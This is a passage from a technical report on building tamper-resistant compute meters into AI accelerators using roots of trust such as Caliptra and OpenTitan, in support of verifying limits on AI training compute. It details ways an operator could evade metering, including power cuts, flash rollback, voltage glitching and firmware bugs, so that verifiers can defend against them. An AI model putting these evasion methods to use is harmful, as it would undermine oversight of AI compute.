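In version 2.0.1, both commands produce only elliptic-curve (ECDSA) signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge. `CM_MLDSA_SIGN` produces ML-DSA signatures, but CHIPS Alliance warns that its keys are not tied to DICE or DPE. The metering firmware would have to create an ML-DSA key after each boot and sign the public half with its leaf key, so that the verifier could trace the new key back to the chip. A large quantum computer could still forge that signature, because the leaf key uses ECDSA.

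Caliptra encrypts such a key and returns it to the caller, which sends it back for each signature. The key's published format has no field that ties it to one caller, so another block with mailbox access could probably use a copy until the next reset, when Caliptra picks a new encryption key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.1* has since replaced this version, so a designer would need to recheck each of these commands.

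### Signing a chain of records

Caliptra can also sign many records at once. CHIPS Alliance reserves PCR4 to PCR30 for values that the rest of the chip sends to the runtime firmware. Every minute, the meter hashes its latest record and sends the hash to Caliptra with the `EXTEND_PCR` command. Caliptra extends the chosen register with the hash, as it does with firmware hashes at boot.

Once an hour, the verifier sends a 32-byte nonce, and the meter passes it to `QUOTE_PCRS_ECC384` or `QUOTE_PCRS_MLDSA87`. Caliptra hashes all 32 registers with the nonce and signs the hash to produce a quote. The verifier takes the register value from the previous quote, extends it with the 60 new records and compares the result with the value in the new quote. If a record is missing, altered or out of order, the values differ. The register keeps accumulating between quotes, so the operator cannot drop an hour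 from the middle of a session.

Another advantage is that the meter cannot rewrite a record once it is in the register. An attacker who takes over the metering firmware at 14:40 can falsify later records but not the 40 already there.

The chain has some weaknesses that a designer would have to work around:

- Caliptra doesn't add these values to its own internal log, so the meter must keep the records and pass them on. The host machine can store them safely enough, because any edit would break the chain.
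- Caliptra signs quotes with the loader's key, which doesn't depend on the metering firmware. An altered meter could put the approved hash in its records and still get a valid quote. The verifier should therefore also ask for a leaf-key signature over the same nonce.
- CHIPS Alliance reserves some commands for the one privileged block but lists no such restriction for `EXTEND_PCR`. Any approved mailbox sender could apparently add junk to the register. That wouldn't erase a record, but the chain would no longer match, and the operator could blame a bug.
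- Each quote comes with a reset counter for every register. According to the specification, the signed digest covers the register values and the nonce, so the verifier shouldn't treat the reset counters as signed evidence.

### Data volumes

If 100,000 chips each produce one record a minute, they produce 144 million records a day, or about 18 GB before signatures. An ECDSA signature on the P-384 curve adds 96 bytes to each record, and an ML-DSA-87 signature adds 4,627 bytes, 36 times the size of the record itself.

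| Signatures | Signing every record | Signing once an hour |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA only | 32 GB a day | 19 GB a day |
| ECDSA and ML-DSA | 699 GB a day | 30 GB a day |

The hourly figures assume that the verifier stores only the signatures from each quote and works out the register values itself. A full response also includes all 32 registers. Sending both kinds of response whole would bring the last figure to about 38 GB.

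Even 699 GB a day averages only 65 megabits a second across the whole site, a small load for a data centre of that size. Storage matters more, because a verifier that keeps everything would accumulate about 255 TB a year from this one operator, compared with 11 TB for hourly signatures. It would also have to check 288 million signatures a day instead of 4.8 million. There would be little reason to avoid signing every record with ECDSA alone, but the case for using the chain is much stronger if the verifier wants protection against quantum computers.

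### Signing speed

CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra's cryptographic mailbox commands "are not meant to be high-performance", but a meter needs few signatures. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's ECDSA engine takes 2.33 milliseconds per signature at 400 MHz. The DPE command also derives the key pair each time, which takes another 2.27 milliseconds. Signing one record a minute would occupy the engine for less than 0.01% of the time. A package with eight compute dies that signed one record per die every second would use less than 4% of the engine's time.

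These times cover only the engine, not the mailbox exchange or the firmware around it. CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification gives no times for ML-DSA. ML-DSA signing time also varies, because the algorithm discards unsuitable attempts and starts again, on average about four times per signature at this security level. With a minute between records, a signature could take a second without causing problems.

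Hashing is much faster. Caliptra's SHA-256 engine needs about 3 microseconds for 1 KiB, or 22 microseconds when the processor feeds it the data. Caliptra's SHA-3 block comes from OpenTitan, so its rates are a fair guide to OpenTitan's hashing. At 100 MHz, the block processes 472 megabits a second for SHA3-512 with protection against attackers who measure power consumption, or 1.18 gigabits without it. Either way, a 128-byte record takes less than 3 microseconds. These are design rates, and firmware would make a finished chip somewhat slower.

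### How a power cut removes records

Suppose a chip starts its 41st boot at 09:00 and sends a quote every hour. By 14:00 it has reported 300 records. It then runs at full speed until 14:59 and extends its register with 59 more. The operator deletes those 59 records without forwarding them and cuts the power, which clears the register before the chip restarts at 15:05. The sequence number and running totals also start over, unless the meter saved them elsewhere.

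The verifier knows that the session lasted at least until 14:00, but it cannot distinguish 59 minutes of full-speed work (about $3.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations) from a crash at 14:01.

An operator could also hide an entire session by booting the chip with no connection to the verifier, training for a week, cutting the power and booting again with the connection restored. If the boot number survives a power cut, the verifier sees boot 41 followed by boot 43 and can ask what happened during boot 42. A random label for each boot would be simpler and need no storage, but the verifier couldn't tell whether a label was missing.

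Metering can also fail while the chip stays on. If Caliptra restarts in the middle of a command, its runtime firmware disables attestation, because its internal state may be corrupt. It erases the secret its keys are derived from, and anything it signs before the next cold boot fails the certificate check. The accelerator can keep computing in the meantime, so an operator that could trigger a reset mid-command might use this to stop the metering, and the reset would look like an ordinary fault.

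### Storage that survives

A chip could store its boot number in fuses, typically using one fuse per step. If it rebooted once a week, it would use up the 64 steps of Caliptra's rollback counters in 15 months. The vendor could add a separate bank of fuses for boots, which would need about 1,800 fuses to cover one reboot a day for five years.

In subsystem mode, the MCU's firmware can burn fuses in the field. It should burn one at every boot and read it back before the meter starts, in case the operator has disturbed the voltage to stop the fuse from burning. An operator could also deliberately use up the counter by rebooting repeatedly. At five minutes per boot, 1,800 fuses last about six days, after which the chip would have to stop signing or start repeating its last boot number. Fuses can't hold the sequence number, since one record a minute for five years is 2.6 million records.

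Caliptra's `CM_DERIVE_STABLE_KEY` command produces the same key after every reset. The meter could authenticate its totals with that key and save them in ordinary flash memory on the board. The operator couldn't edit the totals undetected, but it could copy the flash at 14:00 and write the copy back at 15:00, and the old totals would pass the check. The key also doesn't depend on the metering firmware, so altered firmware could use it to authenticate false totals.

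Some flash chips contain a counter that can only increase, which solves the copying problem. Intel's *RPMC Support Using eSPI OOB (eRPMC) Architecture Specification* (2025) describes authenticated commands for such counters. A meter would raise the counter each time it saved its totals and store the new value with them, so an old copy would have a lower number than the counter. A vendor using Caliptra would have to write this code for the MCU and fit a flash chip that has such a counter.

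A separate TPM on the board could also keep the usage count. CHIPS Alliance describes how a chip could lock a secret in a TPM so that only a particular Caliptra leaf key can release it. That leaf key depends on every firmware update since power-on, so it may be different after a restart. CHIPS Alliance solves this by predicting the next key and locking the secret to it before a planned power cycle. A sudden power cut leaves no time for this, so an operator could make the meter unable to access its totals by updating some firmware and then cutting the power. To prevent this, the chip should lock the secret to the predicted key as soon as an update finishes, not when it shuts down.

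**OpenTitan.** Earl Grey can keep everything in its own flash. Embedded flash typically wears out after about 10,000 erasures. If the meter rotated through 64 KiB, one-sixteenth of the flash, it could save 512 records before erasing anything. At one record a minute, it would erase each part about 1,000 times a year, so the flash would last nearly ten years. The meter should finish writing a new record before it erases an old one, because the operator may cut the power in the middle of a write. Darjeeling has no flash, so its options are the same as Caliptra's.

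As a TPM, Pluton should offer counters that only go up. The signed reports of a TPM 2.0 also include the number of times it has reset, which could almost serve as a boot number. Microsoft has published little about where Pluton stores these values when the power is off or how it stops someone from restoring old ones.

**PSP.** AMD has not documented any lasting counter in its Instinct accelerators that a meter could use. Instinct cards have a small memory chip that stores a list of faulty memory locations, but AMD's Linux driver, which runs on the operator's machine, writes to it. The open-source boot firmware coreboot includes code to set up flash counters for the PSP on some of AMD's PC processors, so AMD is at least familiar with the technique.

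### Checkpoints

The verifier can store most of the state that must survive a reset. At each checkpoint, it sends a nonce, receives a signed total and sequence number, and stores them where the operator can't reach them. An operator that cuts the power can hide only the work done since the last checkpoint. If the network fails, the chip keeps adding records to its chain, and the operator can deliver them later. A day of records from one chip takes up only about 184 KB.

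The remaining gap depends on how often checkpoints occur. An operator that cuts power to 10,000 chips just before an hourly checkpoint hides up to $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 0.36% of the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold. Hiding a whole $10^{25}$-operation run this way would take about 280 outages, or about 3,300 if checkpoints occurred every five minutes. The verifier would see every outage, though not the hidden work.

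After each checkpoint, the verifier could also provisionally record the maximum work the chip can do before the next checkpoint, then replace this figure when the next signed total arrives. If the power fails first, the provisional figure would stand, so an operator would gain nothing by cutting the power early.

Crashes would inflate honest operators' usage records, but probably not by much. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. If each had added an extra hour to the record of one eight-GPU server, the error would have been about 3,400 chip-hours out of 21 million, or 0.016%. The error would be far larger if each interruption cut power to a whole cluster.

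The rule is harder to apply to chips that go long periods without reporting. Some will be in storage or under repair, and others may be working offline. If 10,000 chips are out of contact for 1% of the year and the verifier assumes they worked at full speed, it adds about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to the total, nearly a third of the EU threshold. If it assumes they did no work, operators have an incentive to disconnect. Someone would have to check where the chips were, for example by inspecting them or looking at the building's electricity use. A persistent boot number would also help, because a chip that spent the month in storage should return with the next number in the sequence.

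### Clocks

None of the four designs has a documented clock that keeps the date when the power is off and that the operator can't change. They offer different ways of measuring elapsed time:

| Design | Time source | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | A timer that counts from power-on | The surrounding chip sets its frequency |
| OpenTitan (Earl Grey) | Timers that run from the chip's own oscillators | They stop without power |
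| Pluton, as a TPM | A millisecond clock that the TPM saves periodically | It stops without power and may go back by up to about 70 minutes after a sudden cut, which the TPM flags |
| AMD PSP | On recent EPYC servers, the PSP helps give encrypted virtual machines a time counter that the host can't change | It doesn't give the date, and AMD has documented nothing similar for Instinct |

The dates in Caliptra's certificates are not evidence of the time. Most of them come from the signed firmware image, and the owner identity certificate is always valid from the start of 2023 to the end of 9999.

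The verifier can use its own clock instead. If it issues a nonce at 14:00:00 and receives the signed reply at 14:00:02, the chip signed within those two seconds. The reply also includes the chip's time since boot. If the verifier's clock advances by 3,600 seconds between two checkpoints and the chip's timer by only 1,800, someone has probably changed the timer's frequency. With this comparison, the timer has to be steady only between checkpoints.

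Chips could also take their nonces from a public source. Every minute, the US standards agency NIST publishes a new random value that nobody can know in advance, so a record containing the 14:00 value must date from 14:00 or later. This would suit a treaty with several verifiers, since none of them would have to contact every chip for each new nonce. The public value doesn't show how soon after 14:00 the chip made the record, so each verifier would still need to note when the record arrived.

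A verifier can add up a chip's operations without a clock, but timing helps it judge whether chips were working together. Ten thousand chips that each perform $10^{21}$ operations perform $10^{25}$ in total. That total is much more likely to come from a single training run if the chips all did the work in the same twelve days than if they did it at different times over a year.

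## Judging how well the root of trust is isolated

A root of trust on an accelerator's die is fairly well protected from the programs the accelerator runs. It is less well protected from other firmware on the same processor, and Caliptra's designers do not claim that it could withstand an owner who opens the chip package. A compute meter needs all three kinds of protection, because the chip's owner is the one who gains from a false record.

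### Why metering is harder than cloud security

In data centres, roots of trust mostly protect cloud customers, who want proof that the server they rent booted sound firmware and that the cloud company's staff cannot read their data. The cloud company has little reason to attack its own chips, since it would lose business if anyone found out. Designers worry more about a dishonest technician, who has limited time with each machine and must leave it working, or about another customer on the same hardware.

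An operator under a compute limit owns the chips and can spend months on an attack. It can also buy spares to practise on and hire specialists. If it copies a chip's secret without damaging the chip, it can run any firmware on that chip while an ordinary computer answers the verifier's challenges and signs any number of false, low totals. If the secret comes from near the start of the DICE chain, the computer can also issue itself a certificate that lists the approved metering firmware.

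The damage stays limited if every chip has its own secret. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second does about $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ in a year, or 0.3% of the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold. To hide a run of that size, an operator would need the keys of about 320 chips that worked for a full year, or of all 10,000 chips in a twelve-day run. If the theft destroys the chip, the key is worth much less, because the false records then describe a chip that can't do any work. (The operator could still put an unregistered chip in the same slot and pass it off as the dead one.)

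The main concern is therefore how many chips a single success compromises:

| Failure | Chips affected | Can anyone repair chips already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory copies one chip's secret | One | No, but the verifier can stop accepting that chip's certificate |
| Bug in updatable firmware | Every chip running that release | Yes, with an update |
| Bug in the ROM or the circuits | Every chip with that version of the design | Not unless updatable firmware can work around it |
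| Back door added at the factory | Up to the whole production run | No |
| Thief steals the vendor's signing key | Every chip that accepts the key | Partly, by revoking the key |

Ansari considers it more serious for a state to add a back door during design, manufacturing or packaging than to physically attack single chips, because the back door affects every chip in the run.

### Protection from the accelerator and the host

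Programs on the accelerator cannot read the Caliptra Core's private memory and can reach the Core only through the mailbox and a set of registers. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), a review by the security company NCC Group for Microsoft, praises the mailbox. Circuits enforce the mailbox's rules about locking, the order of steps and message length, so no software bug can switch them off.

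The reviewers were more worried about a hashing circuit that Caliptra shared with the rest of the chip. The lock separating the two sides had a gap, so a malicious block elsewhere on the chip could have interfered while Caliptra was checking new firmware, making it approve a clean image and then run a different one. Kisliakov and colleagues rated this as one of two high-risk findings and recommended blocking the rest of the chip from using the circuit at all. The Caliptra team fixed the code within weeks, and according to CHIPS Alliance, other blocks can no longer reach the circuit's registers in version 2.0.

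Boot code also has to set the bus permissions correctly. In subsystem mode, the MCU's ROM writes the list of hardware blocks that may use the MCU's mailboxes, locks the list, reads it back and halts if anything differs. It does the same for the hashes of the keys that can unlock a production chip for debugging, because any other block on the bus could overwrite those hashes until the lock takes effect. But CHIPS Alliance warns that the lock on the vendor's key hashes can still change after the ROM has finished, so the chip relies on the MCU's later firmware, which would include any meter on the MCU, not to change it.

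For the most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes that the attacker controls all the updatable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own. The key vault stops this attacker from reading the chip's unique secret and the loader and runtime keys derived from it. But an attacker who hijacked Caliptra's runtime could still have the signing hardware sign false totals with a key they can't read. This is less serious than copying the key, because it works only on that chip and only until an update removes the attacker's code. Until then, the false records would look valid to a verifier.

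A root of trust built into the accelerator, such as Caliptra, also takes its power and clock from the surrounding chip. A sudden change in either can make a processor skip an instruction or misread a value, and researchers have caused such faults on some processors using only software that controls voltage or frequency. Anyone reviewing a meter would therefore have to examine the accelerator's power-management firmware too, even if that firmware cannot access the mailbox. A separate chip on the board can have its own power supply and clock, but its wires are exposed.

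Other on-chip monitors have similar limits. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes using performance monitors built into AI hardware to detect attacks that flip bits in a model's weights. The monitors are physically separate from the memory that holds the weights, so a fault in one does not reach the other. However, trusted firmware controls the monitors' settings. *BARE-AI* acknowledges that if an attacker takes over that firmware, the scheme is only as strong as the underlying platform. A compute meter that reads performance counters would depend on firmware in the same way.

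### Protection from other firmware on the same processor

Caliptra's privilege levels apply to the blocks that send it commands. Its runtime firmware accepts over 100 mailbox commands and is supposed to reserve the sensitive ones for callers at the higher level, PL0. The firmware inside the Core isn't divided this way. According to MacDonald and colleagues, it runs in the processor's most powerful mode and in a single address space, so a flaw in one part could expose all of it.

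Other safeguards make such a flaw harder to exploit. Before it finishes, the ROM locks the memory that holds code, and the processor's memory protection makes it difficult to run code placed in data memory. Most of the firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that rules out most memory errors. Kisliakov and colleagues found only one low-impact case of memory corruption, but they did not have time to read all of the hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, where Rust relaxes its checks.

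The caller checks have been less reliable than the memory protections. MacDonald and colleagues reviewed the 295 changes merged into Caliptra's core firmware in roughly seven months after a March 2026 release and found 34 fixes for security bugs. Fifteen of the bugs involved authorisation, authentication, signature checks or race conditions, in which an attacker changes something after the firmware checks it but before the firmware uses it. In five cases, the firmware failed to check the caller's privilege level.

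Two of those five involved commands that a meter might use. `EXTEND_PCR`, which would add each record's hash to the chain, accepted requests from any approved mailbox sender, so another block could have added junk. `CM_DERIVE_STABLE_KEY`, which could protect totals in flash memory, had the same flaw. The maintainers have fixed both, and a verifier could refuse records from any chip whose Caliptra firmware predates the fixes.

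Other fixes on the list would matter even more to a verifier. In one case, Caliptra authorised an image but stored the caller's measurement instead of the one it had calculated. An altered meter that the owner had approved might then have appeared in the verifier's report under a different hash. The only published advisory rated "high" severity concerned a way to bypass authentication of MCU firmware updates, and a Caliptra meter would probably run on the MCU.

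#### The MCU and OpenTitan

The MCU's operating system, Tock, isolates applications from the kernel, so an attacker who hijacked an application shouldn't be able to alter the kernel. The same isolation could keep a metering application separate from the others. But code that touches hardware directly has to run in the kernel, so the driver that reads the accelerator's counters would run there, and the chip's vendor would write it.

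The MCU also runs many other services. CHIPS Alliance's development kit includes firmware updates, attestation, logging and encryption for the links between devices, and several of these process messages from outside the chip. A flaw in the kernel code that supports any of them could affect the meter. A reviewer would therefore have to read the kernel and all its drivers as well as the metering application.

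On OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, the ROM_EXT stage restricts what the owner's firmware can access before handing control to it. These restrictions would protect a meter in ROM_EXT, but a meter in the owner's firmware would have no more protection than the owner's other code. ROM_EXT is also short enough to review thoroughly. The version that MacDonald and colleagues scanned had about 1,300 lines of code, roughly a tenth as many as Caliptra's runtime.

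#### The PSP

AMD's PSP has more duties than any of the open designs. It checks firmware, manages virtual-machine keys and runs trusted applications. Each duty gives outside data another way to reach the processor that would hold the metering key.

A meter would probably run on the PSP alongside other trusted applications. AMD has published little about how well the PSP isolates these applications from each other on Instinct chips, so an outsider cannot tell whether a flaw in, say, the error-handling application would expose the meter's key. Researchers have broken the PSP's protections on several generations of AMD processors. Pluton is also closed and about as hard to judge.

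### Protection from an operator with physical access

CHIPS Alliance's threat model includes attackers who physically have the chip. They may measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions to infer its secrets, or disturb its voltage or temperature, for example by pouring liquid nitrogen over the package. The model excludes every attack that involves removing the package lid or stripping layers from the die, but its threat table lists one such attack, reading the fuses directly, with a recommendation to shield them.

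That is a sensible limit for cloud security, because a technician could hardly open chip packages unnoticed in a busy data hall. But an operator that owns thousands of chips could open them in its own laboratory, and a state could easily afford to ruin a few dozen.

The laboratory's findings from a ruined chip matter most if they apply to other chips. Caliptra scrambles the seed of each chip's secret with what CHIPS Alliance calls a "class" key, a name that suggests all chips of one design share it. If so, recovering this key would be more useful to an attacker than recovering a key unique to the ruined chip, because it would remove one layer of protection from every chip of that design. The attacker would still have to read the fuses of each additional chip.

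Attacks that don't open the chip package mostly take time. Suppose an attacker tries to disturb a security check during boot once a minute and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The first success takes about a week on average. If the firmware adds random delays that cut the success rate tenfold, it takes ten weeks, or one week with ten chips in parallel. Software defences only lower the success rate, and an attacker who keeps the device can keep trying, a point Kisliakov and colleagues made without these numbers.

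The software defences examined in 2023 also had gaps. Only Caliptra's ROM used them, and some critical functions in the ROM lacked them. The defences guarded the order in which code ran but not the values it read from memory. OpenTitan's firmware protects true/false values in memory by storing "true" as 0x739 and "false" as 0x1d4. These patterns differ in eight bits, so flipping one bit cannot turn one into the other, as it could if they were stored as 1 and 0.

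Kisliakov and colleagues urged the Caliptra project to add hardware sensors that detect abnormal voltage or timing. CHIPS Alliance now lists environmental monitoring as a countermeasure against many of these attacks. The sensors probably have to suit each vendor's manufacturing process, so reviewing the open design once would not show whether a particular accelerator has good ones.

The review also described a simpler attack that is common against embedded devices. A well-timed reset during a series of writes can stop a counter, such as a meter's boot number, from going up.

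According to Ansari, RAND's 2024 report also called for more research on keeping governance mechanisms secure in an adversary's possession. For an international agreement, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sets a higher standard than Caliptra's threat model, because the devices would have to resist tampering by states. *BARE-AI* excludes attacks that probe the inside of a chip, on the grounds that they defeat all hardware without tamper resistance. Caliptra's designers could fairly make the same argument, but a treaty body would have to consider these attacks because they are the ones its members are best equipped to carry out.

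Inspections could make up for some of this. Ansari suggests cutting open sample chips to look for tampering and comparing chips with the registry. An operator that had to modify 10,000 chips to hide one training run would struggle to pass random checks. Inspections would help much less against a flaw that the operator can exploit through software, because the chip would look untouched.

### What reviewers have found in the open designs

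In a small 2023 review of Caliptra, two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, loader and runtime. They reported 26 findings, of which none were critical, two were high risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. One high-risk finding concerned the shared hashing circuit. The other concerned the DPE, the part of the runtime that issues keys to the rest of the chip. A request from one part of the chip could change the key that signed another part's reports. Kisliakov and colleagues retested in October 2023 and reported that the Caliptra team had fixed everything, although their table marks one informational finding as an accepted risk.

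MacDonald and colleagues cast a wider net three years later. Their tool, MJOLNIR, runs a series of AI agents. Some look for bugs in one source file at a time, a sceptical reviewer agent rejects weak reports, and another agent tries to demonstrate each remaining bug as a test in the project's own test system. Every agent receives a short description of the project's threat model, since many of these bugs break no general programming rule and are wrong only because the caller should not have had permission. Maintainers then judged the results:

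| Code | Lines | Scans | Confirmed bugs | Reports that maintainers or researchers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 12,500 | 9, with three AI models | 37 | 2 |
| Caliptra MCU ROM and protocols | 12,800 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Caliptra DPE | 14,300 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenTitan ROM_EXT | 1,300 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey circuits | 23,500 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenPRoT services | 7,800 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

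The total of 64 confirmed bugs may be too high, because the researchers did not merge duplicates across the nine scans of Caliptra's runtime, and the 37 bugs counted there may include the same bug several times. More than one maintainer judged 56 of the runtime reports, and they disagreed on 26, mainly because one reviewer cared more about whether an attacker could exploit a bug by itself and another cared more about missing safeguards. The researchers settled these disputes themselves and counted 20 of the 26 as real. This was not an independent audit, since four of the five researchers did the work while at Google, which helped found both Caliptra and OpenTitan. They tested only on simulators and software models, not on finished chips.

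Other results in the study suggest that many bugs remain. The researchers ran MJOLNIR on the March 2026 release, which contained all 34 bugs that developers later fixed. It found 10 of them with one AI model and 17 with a stronger one. In five scans of the runtime with the same model, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan.

Caspia Technologies (2026) has made larger claims about Caliptra's circuits. In a press release advertising its tool for checking chip designs, the company reports 10 critical items and over 50 high-priority findings in more than 300,000 lines of the design. It explains only one kind of finding, that a fault could easily push a controller into a protected state, and doesn't say that Caliptra's maintainers have confirmed any of the findings. MacDonald and colleagues did not scan Caliptra's circuits, so their results neither support nor contradict Caspia's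 claims. The weakness that Caspia describes is close to what the 2023 review criticised in the firmware.

#### Two readings of the bug counts

All this may be good news for the open designs. Outsiders found the bugs because they could read the code, and the maintainers fixed them. Three root-of-trust projects now run MJOLNIR on proposed changes, and it checked more than 800 of them in four months. Nobody can make a similar count for the PSP or Pluton, so a shorter public list of bugs is weak evidence that they are safer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats open source as a requirement for an international scheme, because each party must be able to check the device for itself.

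Less reassuringly, the operator can read the code too. A MJOLNIR scan of Caliptra's runtime cost between about $8 and $180, depending on the AI model, and the tool is public. An operator could scan every release and keep the bugs it finds secret. Maintainers can find and fix bugs in updatable firmware before the operator exploits them, provided that the verifier accepts only recent releases.

Vendors cannot fix a flaw in the ROM or circuits of a chip they have already made. At least eight of the 34 bugs that developers fixed in 2026 were in Caliptra's ROM. One of them left the chip's operating mode out of the measurements behind PCR0 and the loader's certificate, so a verifier who relied on those measurements could not tell whether a chip was in subsystem mode or the weaker passive mode. The fix helps only chips made with the new ROM.

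Because disclosure cannot help owners of chips like these, MacDonald and colleagues have withheld the details of their new findings while fixes are in progress. For metering, I'd give a ROM's age more weight than its number of bugs. A ROM that outsiders have examined for several years before a vendor builds it into a million accelerators is safer than the latest version, even if the latest has more features.

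### Doubts about the security features of current AI chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think the built-in security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough for verification between rival states. This RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and published research, and had not gone through formal peer review.

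Baker and colleagues base part of their case on the industry's record. They cite a graduate student who broke Intel's TPM with a laptop in 2020, despite the product's high security certification, and Intel's own count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's roots of trust and confidential-computing technologies. That count covers several products from two companies, so it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities were in the PSP, and it depends partly on how hard people looked. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some records have improved. iPhone owners, for example, used to break secure boot routinely, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with years-old software.

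Baker and colleagues also criticise how companies build these chips. Academic specialists told them that hardware companies rarely invite leading security laboratories to attack their products, and NVIDIA had no bug bounty programme. Their most disputable criticism is that leading AI chips lack a dedicated security module. They cite NVIDIA's GSP, which does have broader duties, but NVIDIA's accelerators also have the FSP and SEC2, which mainly handle security. Caliptra is designed to give chips a dedicated security module, so this criticism will largely cease to apply if accelerators with Caliptra become common.

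Their other objections would apply even to a well-designed module. Extra security can reduce performance or delay a product, and a chip company under commercial pressure will often choose speed. A verifier may not trust the chip's designer or its factory, as would normally be the case between the United States and China. The operator controls the building and the network. A hardware flaw usually stays there until someone replaces the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

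This last objection is especially strong for a root of trust on the accelerator's die, because replacing a block that takes up a thousandth of the chip means replacing the whole chip. It also gives the operator a reason not to admit a flaw. A verifier that found a flaw in a widely used accelerator would have to choose between replacing the chips at enormous expense and relying on records it could no longer fully trust.

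Baker and colleagues say that existing on-chip features may turn out to be secure enough for verification, and that on-chip mechanisms could eventually leave the smallest margin of error because they observe the computation directly. They also note that an attack on the chips needs people to find or design the flaw, tamper with the hardware or swap a design at the factory, and any of these people could talk to a verifier. Opening thousands of chip packages would involve far more people than exploiting a software flaw, which two engineers can do from their desks. This is one more reason for a verifier to worry most about bugs in shared firmware and ROM.

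## Using an existing block, adding one, or fitting a separate processor

There are three ways to get a compute meter into data centres. A vendor can write new firmware for the processors in chips it has already sold, or build a Caliptra or OpenTitan block into its next chip. The third way is to fit a separate processor beside the accelerator. Firmware is the quickest route but requires the most trust in the vendor. A separate processor requires the least, but so far most designs for one have been proposed and not built.

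| | New firmware in shipped chips | Caliptra or OpenTitan block in the next chip | Separate processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against the operator | No better than the chip's existing protections | Better, because counts stay on the die until the block has signed them | Depends on the enclosure around it |
| Access to workload data | Wide, through processors such as NVIDIA's GSP | Whatever the vendor connects to the block | Network traffic, plus memory reads that an attacker might forge |
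| Dependence on the vendor | Total | High, though outsiders can review the block itself | Lower, but data-centre owners must cooperate |
| Time | Perhaps a year for a simple version | 3.7 to 7.9 years until older chips drop out of frontier use | 2 to 4 years if it fits existing servers easily |

### New firmware for chips already sold

James Petrie and Onni Aarne compare these routes in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA. They consider processors on the AI chip especially promising, because these can read the chip's state directly and an attacker would have to tamper inside the die. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small RISC-V cores on each GPU. Some of them run the GSP, which can reportedly access the whole GPU, including the memory controllers.

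The GSP's firmware is closed, however. The companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggests encouraging companies to open-source existing modules and names the GSP as an example. With the source, a reviewer could confirm that the metering code reads the right registers and releases only the agreed totals. NVIDIA would still sign every build, and the circuits under the firmware would stay secret. NVIDIA might also refuse to publish code that handles many of its driver's functions. Asking it to publish only the metering module would be easier, and would resemble AMD's release of the firmware that manages encrypted virtual machines.

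Software can supplement the firmware. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are working on records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a list of the software that starts in a protected environment, and a session key signs the code and data loaded later. But a developer can run a second job outside that environment and leave no record of it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, says it isn't clear whether the security assumptions behind such environments are acceptable for governance. Cryptographic proofs that need no special hardware would avoid those assumptions, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes them as still "egregiously expensive" for AI.

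### Extending Caliptra or OpenTitan

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also recommends developing an open-source block to monitor the accelerator, possibly by extending OpenTitan or Caliptra. If the block is on the accelerator's die, nobody can divert chips before it is installed, because the factory prints both from the same mask. Reviewers can read the block's design while the vendor keeps the rest of the chip secret.

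The amount of extra work depends on the job. A plain meter needs little beyond the counter connections, lasting storage and clock checks described earlier. Petrie and Aarne want their processor to do more, including repeating some of the accelerator's arithmetic, and suggest matching the speed of one of the 192 compute units on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU. On an accelerator that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, one such unit's share would be about $5 \times 10^{12}$. The Caliptra Core, at 400 MHz and one instruction per cycle, executes at most $4 \times 10^8$, so it is about 13,000 times too slow. It would need its own matrix unit, which would give reviewers considerably more to check.

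They also want room for months of logs. Three months of 128-byte records, written once a minute, take up about 17 MB. Neither design can store that much internally, so most of the log would have to be kept in external memory.

### The flexHEG design

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) has two parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator, checks its use against rules and signs a certificate if the rules are met. A secure enclosure around the processor and accelerator protects them from tampering. Petrie and Aarne keep the two parts independent so that different organisations can build them.

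A meter's enclosure only has to be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can later see whether someone opened it. Tamper-responsive enclosures wipe the keys or destroy the chip when opened, for example by discharging a capacitor into the chip. Petrie and Aarne reserve these for guarantees about future use, where an operator might break the rules openly. A third option is to derive the chip's signing key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure walls, so that cutting the mesh destroys the key.

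*flex HEGs memo* (2024) claims that local checks would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking or even human inspections. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) drops that claim for early versions of the hardware, arguing that nobody could justify so much trust in it without a record of use in the field. It treats occasional inspections, and the chip registry they require, as a practical necessity.

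#### A processor on the data path

Petrie and Aarne's most distinctive proposal, the Interlock, puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Before a job starts, the guarantee processors on different accelerators exchange encryption keys. Each one therefore knows which accelerators are working together, and an undeclared accelerator can't read the traffic.
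2. As the job runs, the developer's software declares each step, such as multiplying two matrices and storing the result at a given address.
3. The guarantee processor reads parts of the inputs and the result, repeats a random sample of the arithmetic and compares the answers.
4. It adds the checked work to a running total and signs the total when data leaves the system.

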